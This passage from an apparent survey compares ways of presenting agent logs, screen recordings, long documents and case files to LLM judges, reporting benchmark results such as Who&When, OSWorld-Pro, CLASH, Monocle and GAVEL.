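| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.0 / 34.1 / 25.4 | 5.2 / 15.5 / 6.9 |
| Average of six models | 20.8 / 27.7 / 25.1 | 3.7 / 13.5 / 8.3 |

Step-by-step beat all-at-once for all six models on long logs and for five of the six on short ones. The advantage on long logs is clearer than it was with GPT-4o. Strangely, GPT-5 found only two decisive steps in 58 long logs when it saw each log whole. The judges used the original prompts and still had to count the steps themselves, so part of the gap may come from miscounting steps rather than misreading the logs.

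Wang and colleagues got better results by combining a global view with a local one. In their method, DCFA, the judge first reads the whole log, draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and proposes a decisive error. A second model then examines only the steps connected to that error and estimates how much correcting each one would help. DCFA found the decisive step in 44.8% of short logs and 20.7% of long ones, averaged over the six models. It needs the right answer to the task to build the corrected version of the run, so it isn't suitable when nobody knows the answer.

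Neither method is consistently better for small models. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters did better step by step in seven of eight comparisons across the two benchmarks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Who&When. On short logs, six of the seven did better all at once. On long logs, three did better step by step, one did better all at once, and three did equally well either way.

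Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the decisive step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier to identify that step from the activations. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short logs, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. However, it was trained on labelled logs, so it may also have learned where errors usually occur.

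The strongest models of 2026 do much better than GPT-4o. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra named the correct step in 52.4% of short logs and 35.7% of long ones, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 50.8% and 35.7%. The paper doesn't state how these models received the logs. They probably read them step by step, because the small models' scores in the same comparison are identical to those models' step-by-step scores. The long-log scores appear to come from only 28 logs.

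All-at-once has improved as well. *CatchBench* (2026) used it on another set of failed runs, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of them, while the best method that looked only at the structure of the runs reached 21.1%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests. These runs aren't the ones in Who&When, so we can't use the two sets of scores to decide which arrangement suits the newest models. Still, the case for cumulative reveal is weaker than it was in 2025, when all-at-once did no better than guessing, because a model can now find about half of the decisive steps in a single reading.

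## Computer-use recordings: OSWorld-Pro's move from many calls to one

Who&When and TraceElephant consist of text logs. A computer-use agent clicks and types in a graphical interface and leaves a long series of screenshots and actions. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built a judge for such recordings as part of their benchmark, OSWorld-Pro. At first they asked the judge about one step and one subgoal at a time, but they eventually gave it the whole recording in a single request.

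### Four labels for every step

OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. In a simple example, the agent opens a presentation, adds a slide at the end, titles it "Closing remarks" and saves the file under a new name. The recordings average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. Each step includes a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action.

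The judge has to give four labels for each step:

- **Target:** which subgoal the agent is working on.
- **Feasibility:** whether the agent could complete that subgoal in this environment if it kept acting appropriately.
- **Progress:** whether the step observably advances the subgoal.
- **Completion:** whether the subgoal is first fully achieved at this step.

Human annotators, who spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, produced 67,264 labels to check the judge against.

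Some labels depend on what happens later. If the agent restarts a subgoal, for example, annotators mark completion only in the final attempt, and a judge reading in order can't know which attempt is final. Even judging progress may require the next screenshot. Wang and colleagues draw each action on top of its screenshot, which suggests that the screenshot shows the screen before the action took effect. If so, the judge can't see whether a click worked until the next one.

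### From about 500 calls to one

The table compares the three designs for a recording with 55 steps and 9 subgoals, close to the average.

| Design | What the judge sees | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One call per step and subgoal | One step and one subgoal | 495, plus follow-ups |
| One call per step, with notes | One step, all subgoals, and the targets it assigned to earlier steps | 55 |
| One call per recording | All steps and all subgoals | 1 |

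The evaluator calls the judge once for each pair of step and subgoal to decide whether the step targets the subgoal. If it does, the evaluator makes further calls for the other three labels. It can run many of these calls at the same time. Wang and colleagues abandoned this design because it needed so many calls and ignored the order of the subgoals. For instance, a step that saves a file could belong to several subgoals when the judge sees it alone.

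Adding notes on earlier steps solved the problem of order, but the calls had to run one after another, which took much longer. The published prompt for this design covers only targets, so asking about the other labels separately would add calls. The judge also received its earlier verdicts without the evidence for them. If it assigned a step to subgoal 4 while the agent was still working on subgoal 3, the mistake would carry into later steps because the judge was not allowed to go back.

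Wang and colleagues then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from previous calls, so they combined the calls into one. The final prompt still forbids returning to earlier subgoals, but the judge can now look at the whole recording before it assigns any subgoal.

OSWorld-Pro doesn't report the accuracy of the two earlier designs, and the judge also changed in many smaller ways along the way. We therefore can't tell from this design history whether moving to a single call made the judge more accurate.

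The single call still contains many narrow questions, and the judge must give 220 labels for a 55-step recording. In the translation study by Domhan and Zhu, judges reported fewer errors when one answer had to cover a long text. The OSWorld-Pro prompt requires an entry for every step, which may prevent that kind of omission.

### Results by label

The table gives macro-F1 for three versions of the final judge. The human row shows how well a second person's independent labels matched the first person's.

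| Judge | Target | Feasibility | Progress | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

With maximum reasoning, Sol comes close to people on targets and completion. Its judgments of whether the agent ever completed a subgoal are correct 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. It is much worse on feasibility and progress. Mistaken targets don't explain this, because Wang and colleagues score each label only where the judge got the previous label right.

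People marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in only 5.1%. Even if all of Sol's "infeasible" labels were correct, it would find only a third of the cases people marked infeasible.

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is subjective. For example, finding a menu option may seem impossible until the agent opens the right submenu. But two people who labelled feasibility independently agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.85), so subjectivity can't explain most of the gap.

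The menu example also shows why judging feasibility may require seeing later steps. Agents spent an average of 18.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal, and the obstacle may become clear only near the end of those steps. Someone who has watched the whole recording can go back and mark the earlier steps infeasible, while a judge reading in order has to guess. But the final judge also had the whole recording and failed to use the later evidence.

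The wording of the question may be part of the reason. Annotators had detailed guidelines, but the published prompt only asks whether the subgoal is feasible. Under one guideline, creating a substitute for a missing resource doesn't normally make the original subgoal feasible. In the charity's transcript, getting the station shop's March figure would therefore be infeasible, even though the agent carried on with February's. The prompt also includes a sample answer in which every subgoal is feasible. Adding the annotators' definitions to the prompt would be an easy test of this explanation.

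A judge that is wrong about which subgoals were feasible can blame the agent for something it couldn't control. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), judgments of an agent's process and of its outcome differ mainly when the environment blocks an agent that acted correctly, or when the agent succeeds in an unexpected but valid way. OSWorld-Pro reduces this problem in its own rankings by using the human labels to decide which subgoals were feasible.

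### How many screenshots does a judge need?

A single request could reach 500 MB, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted it. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, the number of images or the context window. Whether a request fits depends partly on how the evaluator prepares the images. The judge in *MyPCBench* (2026) sends up to 100 screenshots to a small Gemini model, and other evaluators shrink or combine their screenshots.

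*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 931 recordings with human verdicts to test how much of a recording a judge needs to decide whether a phone agent succeeded. The final-state judge receives only the last screenshot and a description of the elements on it. The sliding-window judge splits the task into necessary subgoals and looks for evidence of each in a moving window of screenshots. The simple judge receives up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots in one request. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

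| Model | Final state | Sliding window | Up to 48 screenshots at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4 | 78.1 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8 | 83.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1 | 81.9 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5 | 80.0 | 85.7 |

The simple judge was the most accurate of the three with every model, but its instructions also differed. When GPT-5-mini received the simple judge's prompt with only the last screenshot, it scored 83.8%, over seven points more than the final-state judge. It reached 89.6% with up to 8 screenshots and 90.8% with up to 48, so most of the gain from adding screenshots came from the first few.

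The sliding-window judge also loses accuracy because of its rule for combining results. It accepts a run only if it finds every subgoal completed, and with GPT-5-mini it rejected over a third of the successful runs. Requiring only 80% of the subgoals raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%, still well below the simple judge's.

In another test, Wang, Gu and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from 3 to 192 while keeping the total number of pixels constant.

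| Maximum number of screenshots | Resolution | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 90.3% | 86.7% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.8% | 85.7% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.7% | 82.5% |

The judge's accuracy probably falls when the limit is raised to 192 screenshots because it mainly sees the same images at a lower resolution. Only 12 of the 931 recordings have more than 48 screenshots, so the higher limit adds almost no new images. The drop therefore doesn't show that 192 screenshots overwhelm a judge.

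More calls didn't help here either. WebJudge, a method designed for web agents, rates each screenshot in a separate call, then judges the run from the screenshots it keeps. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 87.6% and used 20 times as many tokens as the simple judge.

Phone recordings are short, and a few images may not be enough to judge longer recordings. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings with a median of 121 steps. It creates failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a similar task. In one, the instruction is to draw a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested. The judge has to notice the wrong shape among 115 otherwise sensible steps.

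OSWorld-Pro compares judges that receive a whole recording in one request with judges that search it by opening screenshots themselves. On the hardest 528 cases, searching raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, from 68.6% to 80.9%. Searching lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's balanced accuracy from 77.6% to 70.4% and barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Sending the whole recording at once is therefore not always best, even when the model accepts it.

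Narrower questions may also help. In *Odysseys* (2026), a judge that checked web agents' runs one requirement at a time agreed with people much better (kappa 0.788) than one that gave a single verdict on the whole run (0.508). According to *MyPCBench*, each narrow check includes the full recording. However, the single-verdict judge came from another project, so the two judges may differ in more than the question.

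### The same step with and without what follows

OSWorld-Pro can't show how later steps affect a judge, because Wang and colleagues changed too much between designs. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only what the judge saw. Six models scored each action from 0 to 1 in recordings from ALFWorld, a text-based household game.

In one recording, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but at first it puts the mug away cold. The table shows how a decision model called JEV scored some of the actions when asked whether each one helped achieve the goal.

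| Action | Recording up to the action | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

JEV scores the steps that lead to heating the mug much higher when given the whole recording. The pointless second look still scores low and the score for putting the cold mug away falls, so knowing that the agent succeeded doesn't raise every score. However, JEV still scores putting the cold mug away above going to the microwave, so the whole recording doesn't fully correct its scoring.

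JEV's scores also depend on the question asked. Liu and colleagues gave JEV whole recordings and compared its scores for actions that completed a subgoal with those for actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when they asked whether each action helped, but only 0.05 when they asked whether the task would succeed, since the correct answer to the second question is the same for every action in a recording.

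They also used JEV's scores as an extra training signal for a small agent. Without them, the trained agent completed 72.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. With them, it achieved the following success rates:

| Question to JEV | Recording up to the action | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 69.3% |
| Did the action help? | 78.3% | 82.9% |

Seeing the whole recording improved results with one question and worsened them with the other. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it improved JEV's results by 4.8 points when the question was whether the action helped, and made little difference with the other question. Testing only one question could have led to the wrong conclusion about the value of later steps.

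These results concern how much credit a judge gives to useful actions. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, looked at errors, asking five judges about 30 incorrect and 30 correct steps by tool-using agents. Across the five judges, those who saw each run only up to the step in question flagged 99 of 150 incorrect steps and 34 of 150 correct ones. Showing them the complete run halved the false alarms to 17, but they also caught slightly fewer errors, 92 of 150.

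The sample is small, and Xia and colleagues were mainly investigating a software fault that had removed the agents' tool calls from the text, leaving 53 of the 60 steps blank. Later context seemed to help Claude Opus 5 find 15 more errors when it read the faulty text, but only two more when the calls were restored. Evaluators who compare ways of presenting a run should first check that the judge receives the actions it is supposed to assess.

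### Judging while the agent is still working

All the recordings so far were complete before anyone judged them, so the evaluators could choose whether to show the judge the later steps. When a judge must approve an action before the agent takes it, there are no later steps to show.

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, designed their judges for this situation. At each step, the judge receives the information the agent had and the agent's output. It doesn't see later steps or its own earlier verdicts, and it continues through the run even if it has flagged an error. This is cumulative reveal without the stop rule or early commitment that can affect other versions.

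The agents handled customer service requests and data analysis tasks. People who could see the complete run then checked the judges' flags. Of 1,131 flags, they found 555 fully correct, 289 in the right place but badly explained, and 287 unjustified. In one case, a judge objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step in a coding task.

The absence of later steps can't explain all the unjustified flags. GPT-OSS-120B saw the same text at low and high reasoning effort, but 41% of its flags were unjustified at low effort, compared with 16% at high effort. The annotators reviewed only flagged steps, so *Counsel* doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed or how often they flagged a sound step.

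The prompt includes a rule for judging unfinished work. If the agent says it will do something, the judge should assume it will do so in the next step, unless the run is ending. A similar rule would let a judge accept step 4 of the charity's transcript for now.

Pisupati and colleagues also tried a judge that checked each output of a customer service agent and could request one retry. They gave the judge examples of earlier flags. The agent's results improved significantly only when every example was a flag that people had found fully correct, and even then the improvement was small.

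They chose to hide later steps partly because the data might help train models that score individual steps. Scores used during a run have to work without later evidence. But if the scores are needed only for training after the run ends, Liu and colleagues' results suggest showing the judge the whole run.

Liu and colleagues propose delaying or revising scores as later steps arrive. A judge can do this during a run if the action can be undone. If it can't, the judge has to decide before the action, when it may already have most of the evidence. In the charity's transcript, a judge that checks the report just before the agent sends it has as much evidence as one that reads the transcript afterwards, and it can still stop the agent from sending the report.

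## Long documents: contradictions, missing definitions and overall structure

In a long report, manual or story, two statements that contradict each other can be many pages apart. An evaluator that splits the text before judging it can catch the contradiction only if both statements fall in the same piece, which rarely happens.

### How often two passages meet

Suppose an evaluator cuts a document of N passages into separate windows of w passages each. The document contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs of passages. Each of the N/w windows contains w(w − 1)/2 pairs, which makes N(w − 1)/2 for all the windows together. The share of pairs that ever meet in one window is therefore

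(w − 1)/(N − 1)

If a document of 40 passages is split into non-overlapping windows of five, about 10% of passage pairs (4/39) fall within the same window. The share rises to 23% with windows of ten, and to only 49% when the document is cut in half.

Overlapping the windows by moving forward one passage at a time raises the share to only 19%. The judge then needs 36 requests instead of 8, and it still never sees two passages together that are more than four apart. Sending the eight original windows in every combination of two would cover every pair of passages, but that takes 28 requests of ten passages each, so the judge reads seven times as much text as in whole-context presentation. Comparing single statements two at a time takes even more requests. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) gives the number as 435 for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100.

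The formula counts all pairs equally, but the conflicting passages are much closer together in some contradictions than in others. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models write thousands of stories and measured the distance between each fact and the passage that contradicts it. The average distance was 31.0% of the story's length for contradictions about geography, 29.7% for dates and times, 23.8% for quantities and only 4.7% for narrative perspective. Two points chosen at random in a text are a third of its length apart on average, so the passages in a geographical contradiction are almost as far apart as a random pair.

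A window of five passages out of 40 covers 12.5% of the text. Two passages 4.7% of the text apart fall in the same window about 62% of the time (1 − 4.7/12.5), but two passages 31% apart never do. Isolated segments might therefore expose many slips in perspective but few errors of geography. The real distances could be larger, because an automated checker found the contradictions and may have missed those between the most distant passages.

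### Plot holes in short and longer stories

Dr Watson's war wound is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether language models detect contradictions like this, which are a common type of plot hole.

To create a plot hole, the researchers took a fact from the first act of a story and had a model rewrite the story as if the opposite were true. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, and people checked that each result contained a contradiction. The main collection has 207 flawed and 207 unaltered stories, averaging 731 words. A second collection has 97 flawed and 103 unaltered stories, averaging 2,703 words.

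The judges saw each story whole. The table gives two percentage scores for each collection. Accuracy is the share of stories that the judge correctly classified as flawed or sound. The location score also requires a judge that correctly reports a flaw to point to the right sentences.

| Judge | Short: accuracy | Short: location | Longer: accuracy | Longer: location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
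| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| Always answering "no plot hole" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Model that compares two sentences at a time | 53 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| People | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |

On the longer stories, only o1 did clearly better than guessing, since accuracy on 200 stories has a margin of error of about seven points either way. These stories are still short compared with the reports in LongJudgeBench, but the models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones may do better. The two collections also differ in genre as well as length, since the longer stories are all fairy tales, while the short ones also include myths, legends and historical fiction.

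The model that compares two sentences at a time is an extreme form of isolated-segment judging. It examined every pair, so the distance between sentences didn't matter, but it still failed almost completely at locating the flaw. Ahuja and colleagues explain that two statements can seem to contradict each other when the rest of the story reconciles them. For example, a character may be rich in one sentence and poor in another because she lost her money in between. Some of the failure may be due to the limitations of this model, which was small and trained to classify sentence pairs, but a pair of passages often isn't enough evidence for any judge.

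Models that saw the whole story still raised false alarms and settled on answers early. They mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction or lost track of which characters were still alive. Reasoning models tended to settle on a suspected plot hole and stay with it even when it was wrong. On the longer stories, o3-mini's location score fell from 46% at low reasoning effort to 7% at high effort. The student readers' mistakes were mostly overlooked details. They raised fewer false alarms than the best models but missed more plot holes.

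Li and colleagues got better results with a more structured judge. Their checker runs o4-mini over a story with a separate prompt for each of five types of error, such as timeline or characterisation. It collects suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction. In 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 550, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 171. They earned a dollar per story and finished within two days, so they probably read fast, and the comparison is weak evidence of what a careful editor would find. Li and colleagues did not test a single general prompt, so it is unclear how much the separate prompts helped.

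An evaluator can also provide the whole document but ask about only one part of it. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) gives the judge the full story but counts a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages is in the final chapters. Focus Sentence Prompting takes a similar approach to translations. For stories, the evaluator could repeat the request for each group of chapters, which would still cover every pair of passages.

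A judge may need this kind of help even if the text fits easily in its context window. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered questions that required evidence from several chapters of a story. It answered all 176 correctly when given only the relevant chapters, about 14,000 tokens. It did much worse when given all the chapters so far, typically about 80,000 tokens. Its score was then about the same as with a retrieval system, which led to 158 correct answers. Searching for unknown contradictions is probably even harder than answering these questions.

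### Asking again after each answer

A judge that finds one contradiction may stop looking for others. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deleting the sentences the judge reports and asking again, until the judge finds nothing more. A final request then filters out the doubtful sentences from those collected. With GPT-4o and a Llama model, this method identified the inconsistent sentences better than three others did, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained an inconsistency.

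Deleting sentences can also remove the evidence for another flaw. If a judge reported the charity's table for the harbour shop's figure before noticing the north shop's, deleting the table would remove the evidence for the second flaw. The problem seldom arose in this experiment, because the flawed documents averaged about 38 sentences and each contained only one or two inconsistent ones. Tan and colleagues leave the effect of document length to future work.

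### The same two clauses with more or less context

Policy manuals are a more practical case than fiction, because different people revise different parts over the years. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions in 100 policy documents from a local government and 43 from the University of South Florida. The researchers planted most of the contradictions by writing a clause that conflicted with a real rule and placing it in the same document or another one.

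The local government's documents contain 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. A system called CLASH reduces this number before the main judge reads any pairs. For each clause, a model writes a one-sentence summary of what the clause does and whom it covers. The model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, which helps a search program find real clauses with a similar meaning. This leaves about 31,000 pairs, and a small model discards all but 490 of them. Those 490 pairs include 92 of the 100 planted contradictions.

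The main judge then examines the remaining pairs one at a time. The table shows GPT-5.1's results with and without the clauses around each pair.

| What the judge reads | Local government: found of 100 | False alarms | University: found of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two clauses alone | 81 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| Each clause with five more on either side | 76 | 5 | 43 | 6 |

The extra context removed about four fifths of the false alarms and at most five correct detections. A policy often states a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next, so a judge that sees only the rule may flag a conflict with a clause elsewhere. The context may also show that the two clauses apply to different people, such as professors and office staff.

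Sami and colleagues also gave two other models, Mistral Large and Llama-4-Maverick, one complete document at a time and asked for all the contradictions in it. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions but raised seven or eight false alarms for every correct report. Their F1 was between 0.20 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for CLASH on the same contradictions.

These models had no trouble finding distant passages, but they didn't check each possible contradiction a second time. CLASH does, and its first stage is just as indiscriminate as they are, keeping 844 candidate pairs at the university to catch 50 planted contradictions. A fairer comparison would use another request to check each item on the whole-document judge's list. This approach might work well for a document that fits in the context window, and would avoid searching millions of pairs.

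Contradictions between documents were harder to confirm than contradictions within one. In the local government's policies, the judges that saw the surrounding clauses found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. In an earlier test, *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), contradictions within a document were instead generally the hardest type, with accuracy ranging from 0.6% to 45.6%. CLASH gives its judge the two clauses, which may explain the difference if finding the pair is the hard part of checking a single document.

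The judge did worse when it could use tools to retrieve more text than when it was given a fixed amount of context. The best F1 for the local government was 0.69 with tools and 0.84 without them, and for the university it was 0.73 with tools and 0.87 without. Sami and colleagues suggest that the judge used irrelevant material in the additional text to explain away real conflicts. Once the evaluator has identified the two passages, a few neighbouring clauses are usually enough context.

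CLASH also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. In one, a university regulation allows the dismissal of an employee without permanent status and denies any right to file a grievance about it, but another regulation allows such employees to file a grievance if the university applies a regulation wrongly.

### Flaws that only a first-time reader notices

Seeing more of the text makes contradictions easier for a judge to notice but other flaws harder. Suppose a report uses the term "adjusted takings" on page 2 and explains it on page 9. Someone reading from the beginning is confused for seven pages. A judge given the whole report already has the definition, so it may rate page 2 as clear.

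The same can happen with a step in an argument. A proof may introduce a quantity whose purpose becomes clear only a page later, or assembly instructions may fail to mention that a screw from step 2 has to stay loose until step 11. A judge that knows the later steps can easily fill in the missing reason.

The three main ways of presenting a text handle an unfamiliar term differently:

| Where the text explains the term | Whole-context presentation | Cumulative reveal | Isolated segments |
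|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first use | No problem arises | No problem arises | The judge may raise a false alarm |
| After its first use | The judge may overlook the delay because it knows the meaning | The judge meets the term before the explanation | The judge can't tell whether an earlier segment explains it |
| Nowhere | The judge can check the whole text | The judge can be sure only at the end | The judge can't be sure |

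A judge that sees the whole document can still examine the order of the text when the evaluator asks. The judge could list every technical term with the passage where it first appears and the passage that explains it, and a simple program could then compare the positions. This would catch late definitions without incremental reading. Such a list works less well for steps that make sense only in hindsight, because it is hard to list in advance what a reader might find puzzling.

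Cumulative reveal is more useful for those steps. The judge has to write down its confusion before it reads the explanation, so knowing the ending can't change that record. The evaluator should still let the judge read on, because good mystery writers withhold information deliberately and report writers may reasonably promise to explain something in the next section. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish real contradictions from surprise endings. A judge reading in order could record an open question, then note where, if anywhere, the text answers it. The evaluator can decide afterwards whether a delay of one paragraph or seven pages is a flaw in that kind of text.

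### Does whole-context grading teach models to write badly?

How a judge reads may also affect the models trained on its scores. In reinforcement learning, a judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Commenters on an online forum have suggested that this could make models harder to understand, because a model whose judge always sees the entire record of its work may learn to write as if its reader had seen everything too. One commenter wondered whether a judge that sees a random fragment would teach models to write more clearly, since each passage would have to make sense by itself.

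This is a conjecture, though the mechanism is plausible. An agent might invent the abbreviation "HS-M" for the harbour shop's March file while taking notes, then use it in the final report. A judge with the full transcript would understand the abbreviation and have no reason to lower the score, but the charity's manager, who sees only the report, wouldn't know what "HS-M" means.

But a judge shown only a random fragment is a poor substitute for that manager. It would penalise a passage for relying on a term defined two pages earlier, and a model trained on such scores might learn to explain every term again in every paragraph. A judge that sees exactly what the reader will see, from the beginning, would give a more accurate signal. If an agent wrote the report, the judge should therefore see the report without the agent's working notes.

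Testing the conjecture would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a judge that sees everything and one with a judge that sees only what a reader sees. People shown only the final answers could then rate the answers' clarity. A second judge should still check the answers against the full record.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

Overall structure is the hardest quality to judge from pieces, since a report can be repetitive even if every section is good. *Monocle* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine close reading of the parts with an assessment of the whole.

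Monocle divides a text into chunks, such as the sections of a scientific paper. It also divides the source material, pairing each chunk with the notes and results it should cover. A local judge scores each chunk from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including structure, coverage and logic, and explains every score. A global judge then receives every chunk with its local scores and explanations, and scores the whole text on the same qualities.

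The global judge can therefore still detect a contradiction between the introduction and the results, which a plain average of section scores would miss. But it also receives the earlier scores, which could influence its verdict in the way Kapetanovic and colleagues found with prior scores.

The judges can also receive up to five examples with human scores. Each example for the local judge contains a section, its score and an explanation. The global judge's examples leave out the text, because five complete papers would make its input very long. Wang and colleagues choose the texts for people to score as examples by running Monocle several times on each candidate and picking those whose scores vary most.

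The method was tested on 92 papers that language models had written and human annotators had scored. The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores matched the human ranking, measured by Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Arrangement | Examples with human scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper scored directly | None | 0.228 |
| Whole paper scored directly | Yes | 0.205 |
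| Monocle | None | 0.351 |
| Monocle | Local judge only | 0.479 |
| Monocle | Both judges | 0.550 |
| Monocle | Both judges, examples chosen at random | 0.389 |

Without examples, dividing the task raised the correlation by 0.12. With only 92 papers, each of these correlations has a margin of error of up to 0.2, so the gain could be partly due to chance. Well-chosen examples added another 0.20, while random ones added only 0.04. Most of Monocle's advantage therefore depends on the examples, but they didn't help the direct judge at all, perhaps because they lengthened an already long input.

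Larger models didn't consistently do better. When given examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.568 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.540, but GPT-4o scored only 0.479, lower than its smaller version did.

Wang and colleagues never average the local scores without a global judge, so we don't know whether the final look at the whole paper improves the result. They also report a single correlation for all five qualities, which could rise because the judge notices more local flaws, even if it gets no better at assessing structure. The human scoring may also favour Monocle, since the annotators, like Monocle, scored the sections and the paper separately.

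### Gavel: one pass, chunk by chunk or search

In the Monocle experiment, the final judge gets the full text back. When the material is much longer, an evaluator may want to avoid rereading all of it. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared three ways to process the files of US civil rights lawsuits, where one case can include dozens of documents and more than 100,000 tokens.

Their aim is to evaluate summaries of these cases. An evaluator with a summary by a legal expert can compare the two, using a list of 26 items such as the filing date, the judge's name and the terms of any settlement. Without an expert summary, a model first has to find the 26 items in the case file. The three methods differ in how they do this:

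- **One pass:** the model receives all the documents in chronological order and looks for one item. The evaluator repeats the request for each of the 26 items.
- **Chunk by chunk:** the model reads the file in chunks of 16,000 tokens, again for one item at a time. With each chunk, it receives the values it has recorded so far, and it keeps them or adds new ones.
- **Search:** the model can list the documents, search them for words or patterns and read up to 10,000 tokens at a time. It records values as it goes and can replace them. In the best version, a separate agent looks for each item.

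The score combines precision and recall, using items that people extracted from the expert summaries as the correct answers.

| Method | Model | Score | Tokens per case (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | 4.4 million |
| Search | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 | 2.8 million |
| Chunk by chunk | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 | 6.8 million |

The search method used 36% fewer tokens than one pass and 59% fewer than reading chunk by chunk, and the estimates are based on these percentages. The estimates also imply that an average case file has about 170,000 tokens, since the model reads the file 26 times in the one-pass method.

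The one-pass method scored highest, but it used a different model, GPT-4.1, which could take in a million tokens at once. Qwen3 might have scored lower with the same method. Only the search and chunk results are directly comparable, and search scored 4.7 points higher.

The chunk method reveals the document incrementally but not cumulatively. After the first chunk, the model carries forward only its list of recorded values and can't check an entry against the earlier text. Suppose the model records a trial date from an early filing, but the parties later settle before trial. The model needs to remove the date when it reaches the settlement, but its task is to keep old values or add new ones. Dou and colleagues attribute most of the method's low score to incorrect values that persist in this way. The searching model can correct its list, so its advantage may come from being allowed to revise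 as well as from choosing what to read.

Some of the chunk method's apparent errors may be correct, because a model loses points for reporting a fact that is in the case file but that the expert left out of the summary. This is most likely to affect a method that reads everything, and the chunk method had very high recall.

The searching model read far less. Across 40 cases, its 26 agents made 2,551 requests to read a passage, or about 2.5 per item in each case. At no more than 10,000 tokens each, these passages cover less than 15% of an average file. The model missed more items than the other methods but made fewer false reports. One agent looking for all 26 items did worse than a separate agent for each item.

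Dou and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten medical reviews, each about 60,000 tokens long, with a list of 29 items such as the health condition and the benefits of treatment. The search method scored highest, at 39.5, and used 77% fewer tokens than one pass and 83% fewer than reading chunk by chunk. Ten reviews are too few for a firm ranking. They were also easy to search, because the researchers had split each one into labelled sections, such as methods and results, and the agent could see the labels before opening anything.

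## Clinical notes: facts left out

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. To notice that a note leaves out a drug allergy, for example, a judge has to compare the note with the transcript of the consultation.

### Missing lines

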